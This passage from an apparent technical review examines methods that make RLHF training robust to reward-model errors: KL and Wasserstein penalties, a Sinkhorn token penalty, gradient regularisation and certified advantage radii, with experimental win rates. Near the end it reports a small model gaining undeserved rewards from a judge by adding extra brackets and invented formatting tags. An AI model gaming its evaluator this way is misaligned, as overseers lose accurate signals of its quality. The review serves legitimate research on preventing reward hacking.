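If the rare responses are really no better than the others, the reward model's error rises by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so the error's Lipschitz constant is at least 20. Choosing β amounts to assuming an upper limit on this constant, so the penalty doesn't remove the need for one.

A similar result holds for the KL penalty, except that the permitted errors depend on π₀ rather than on distance. If π₀ gives a response with probability q, the penalty protects against overrating that response by up to β·ln(1/q). With β = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 for a response with probability one half and about 1.4 for one with probability one in a million. The penalty can therefore handle a sudden jump in the error between similar responses if one of them is rare, but it gives little protection if the reward model overrates a common response.

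Ichihara and colleagues tested both penalties on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses (here 128) and a reward model picks the best. For the Wasserstein penalty, the distance between responses was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This isn't a true metric, since the distance between two responses can exceed the sum of their distances to a third, but the inequality above still holds. They counted how often each method beat plain best-of-N according to a stronger reward model, on three datasets with five weaker reward models each.

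The version of the Wasserstein method that matches the theorem won between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons, where 50% is a tie. In eight of the 15 settings, the best β on the development data was 0.001 or less, which nearly removes the penalty. The matching KL version did worse than plain best-of-N in every setting, with win rates between 1.4% and 42.3%. An older Wasserstein method that always picks a single response reached 62.2% in its best setting, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether actual reward errors satisfy the theorems' conditions. The experiments with meaning-preserving changes give reason to doubt that they do, because if a reward model's score drops sharply when someone paraphrases a good response, its error must also change sharply.

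*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) applies a Wasserstein penalty during training, one token at a time. In its example, the correct answer to a question about a picture is "cat", but one policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". If neither policy's probabilities overlap with the original policy's, KL is infinite for both. A Wasserstein distance between token embeddings is smaller for "kitten" than for "table".

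Computing this distance exactly over the whole vocabulary at every token would take too long. The method instead uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version computed by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. It considers only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most likely tokens under each policy. The calculation also gives each token its own penalty, which the training algorithm subtracts from the reward. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

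With a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the results over those of KL training in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries was 53.2%, which could be chance if it also comes from 250 comparisons. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, so they mostly discouraged the same changes.

These results favour the Wasserstein penalty as a training method, but they don't provide a shift guarantee. A small distance at each token doesn't imply a small distance between whole responses, because early differences can spread to later tokens. Token embeddings may also put words with opposite meanings close together, which would make the penalty small for a change that reverses the meaning of a response.

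### Smoothness in the weights

Some recent methods also make training smoother, but in the network's weights instead of its inputs. For example, the function f(x) = w·x has slope w in the input x and slope x in the weight w. If w = 0.01 and x = 1,000, the function is nearly flat in the input but very steep in the weight. A guarantee about new prompts or responses needs the slope in the input.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the squared gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights. Training then favours policies whose average reward changes little when the weights do. They connect this to input smoothness in two steps. If the policy adds normally distributed noise to its actions and the reward model's gradient doesn't change too quickly, flatness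 in the weights limits how often the policy produces a steep pair, meaning two responses within a distance δ whose rewards differ by more than K. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L and K is greater than Lδ, the reward model must be wrong about every steep pair. Its Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·p,

where σ is the sigmoid and p is the probability that two random responses form a steep pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013.

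Eliminating steep pairs leaves other sources of error. A smooth reward model can still be wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat regions where the reward is incorrect. They also note that language models don't choose responses by adding normal noise, and that the theory requires a distance between responses under which the true reward is Lipschitz. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, there may be no such distance with a useful constant.

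The gradient penalty nevertheless performed well in experiments. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. On school mathematics with a language model as judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% accuracy with the gradient penalty, 55.5% with the KL penalty and 1.9% with neither. A smaller model trained without a penalty learned to get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Some developers had already dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer, so an alternative that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point is useful.

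Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider changes to the reward model's weights. During training, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. This difference is the response's advantage A. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a vector of features h by weights w and adds a constant, so A = w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is now the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector of length τ changes A by at most τ·‖h − h̄‖, so no change shorter than

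|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

can reverse the sign of the advantage. For an advantage of 0.5 and a feature difference of 10, this certified radius is 0.05. The method gives less weight to responses with a small radius, and in most of their tests it had a higher win rate than the alternatives. The radius is exact and cheap to compute, but it holds only for the responses already in the group. A new prompt or response changes h, and limiting that change again requires a Lipschitz constant for the layers below.
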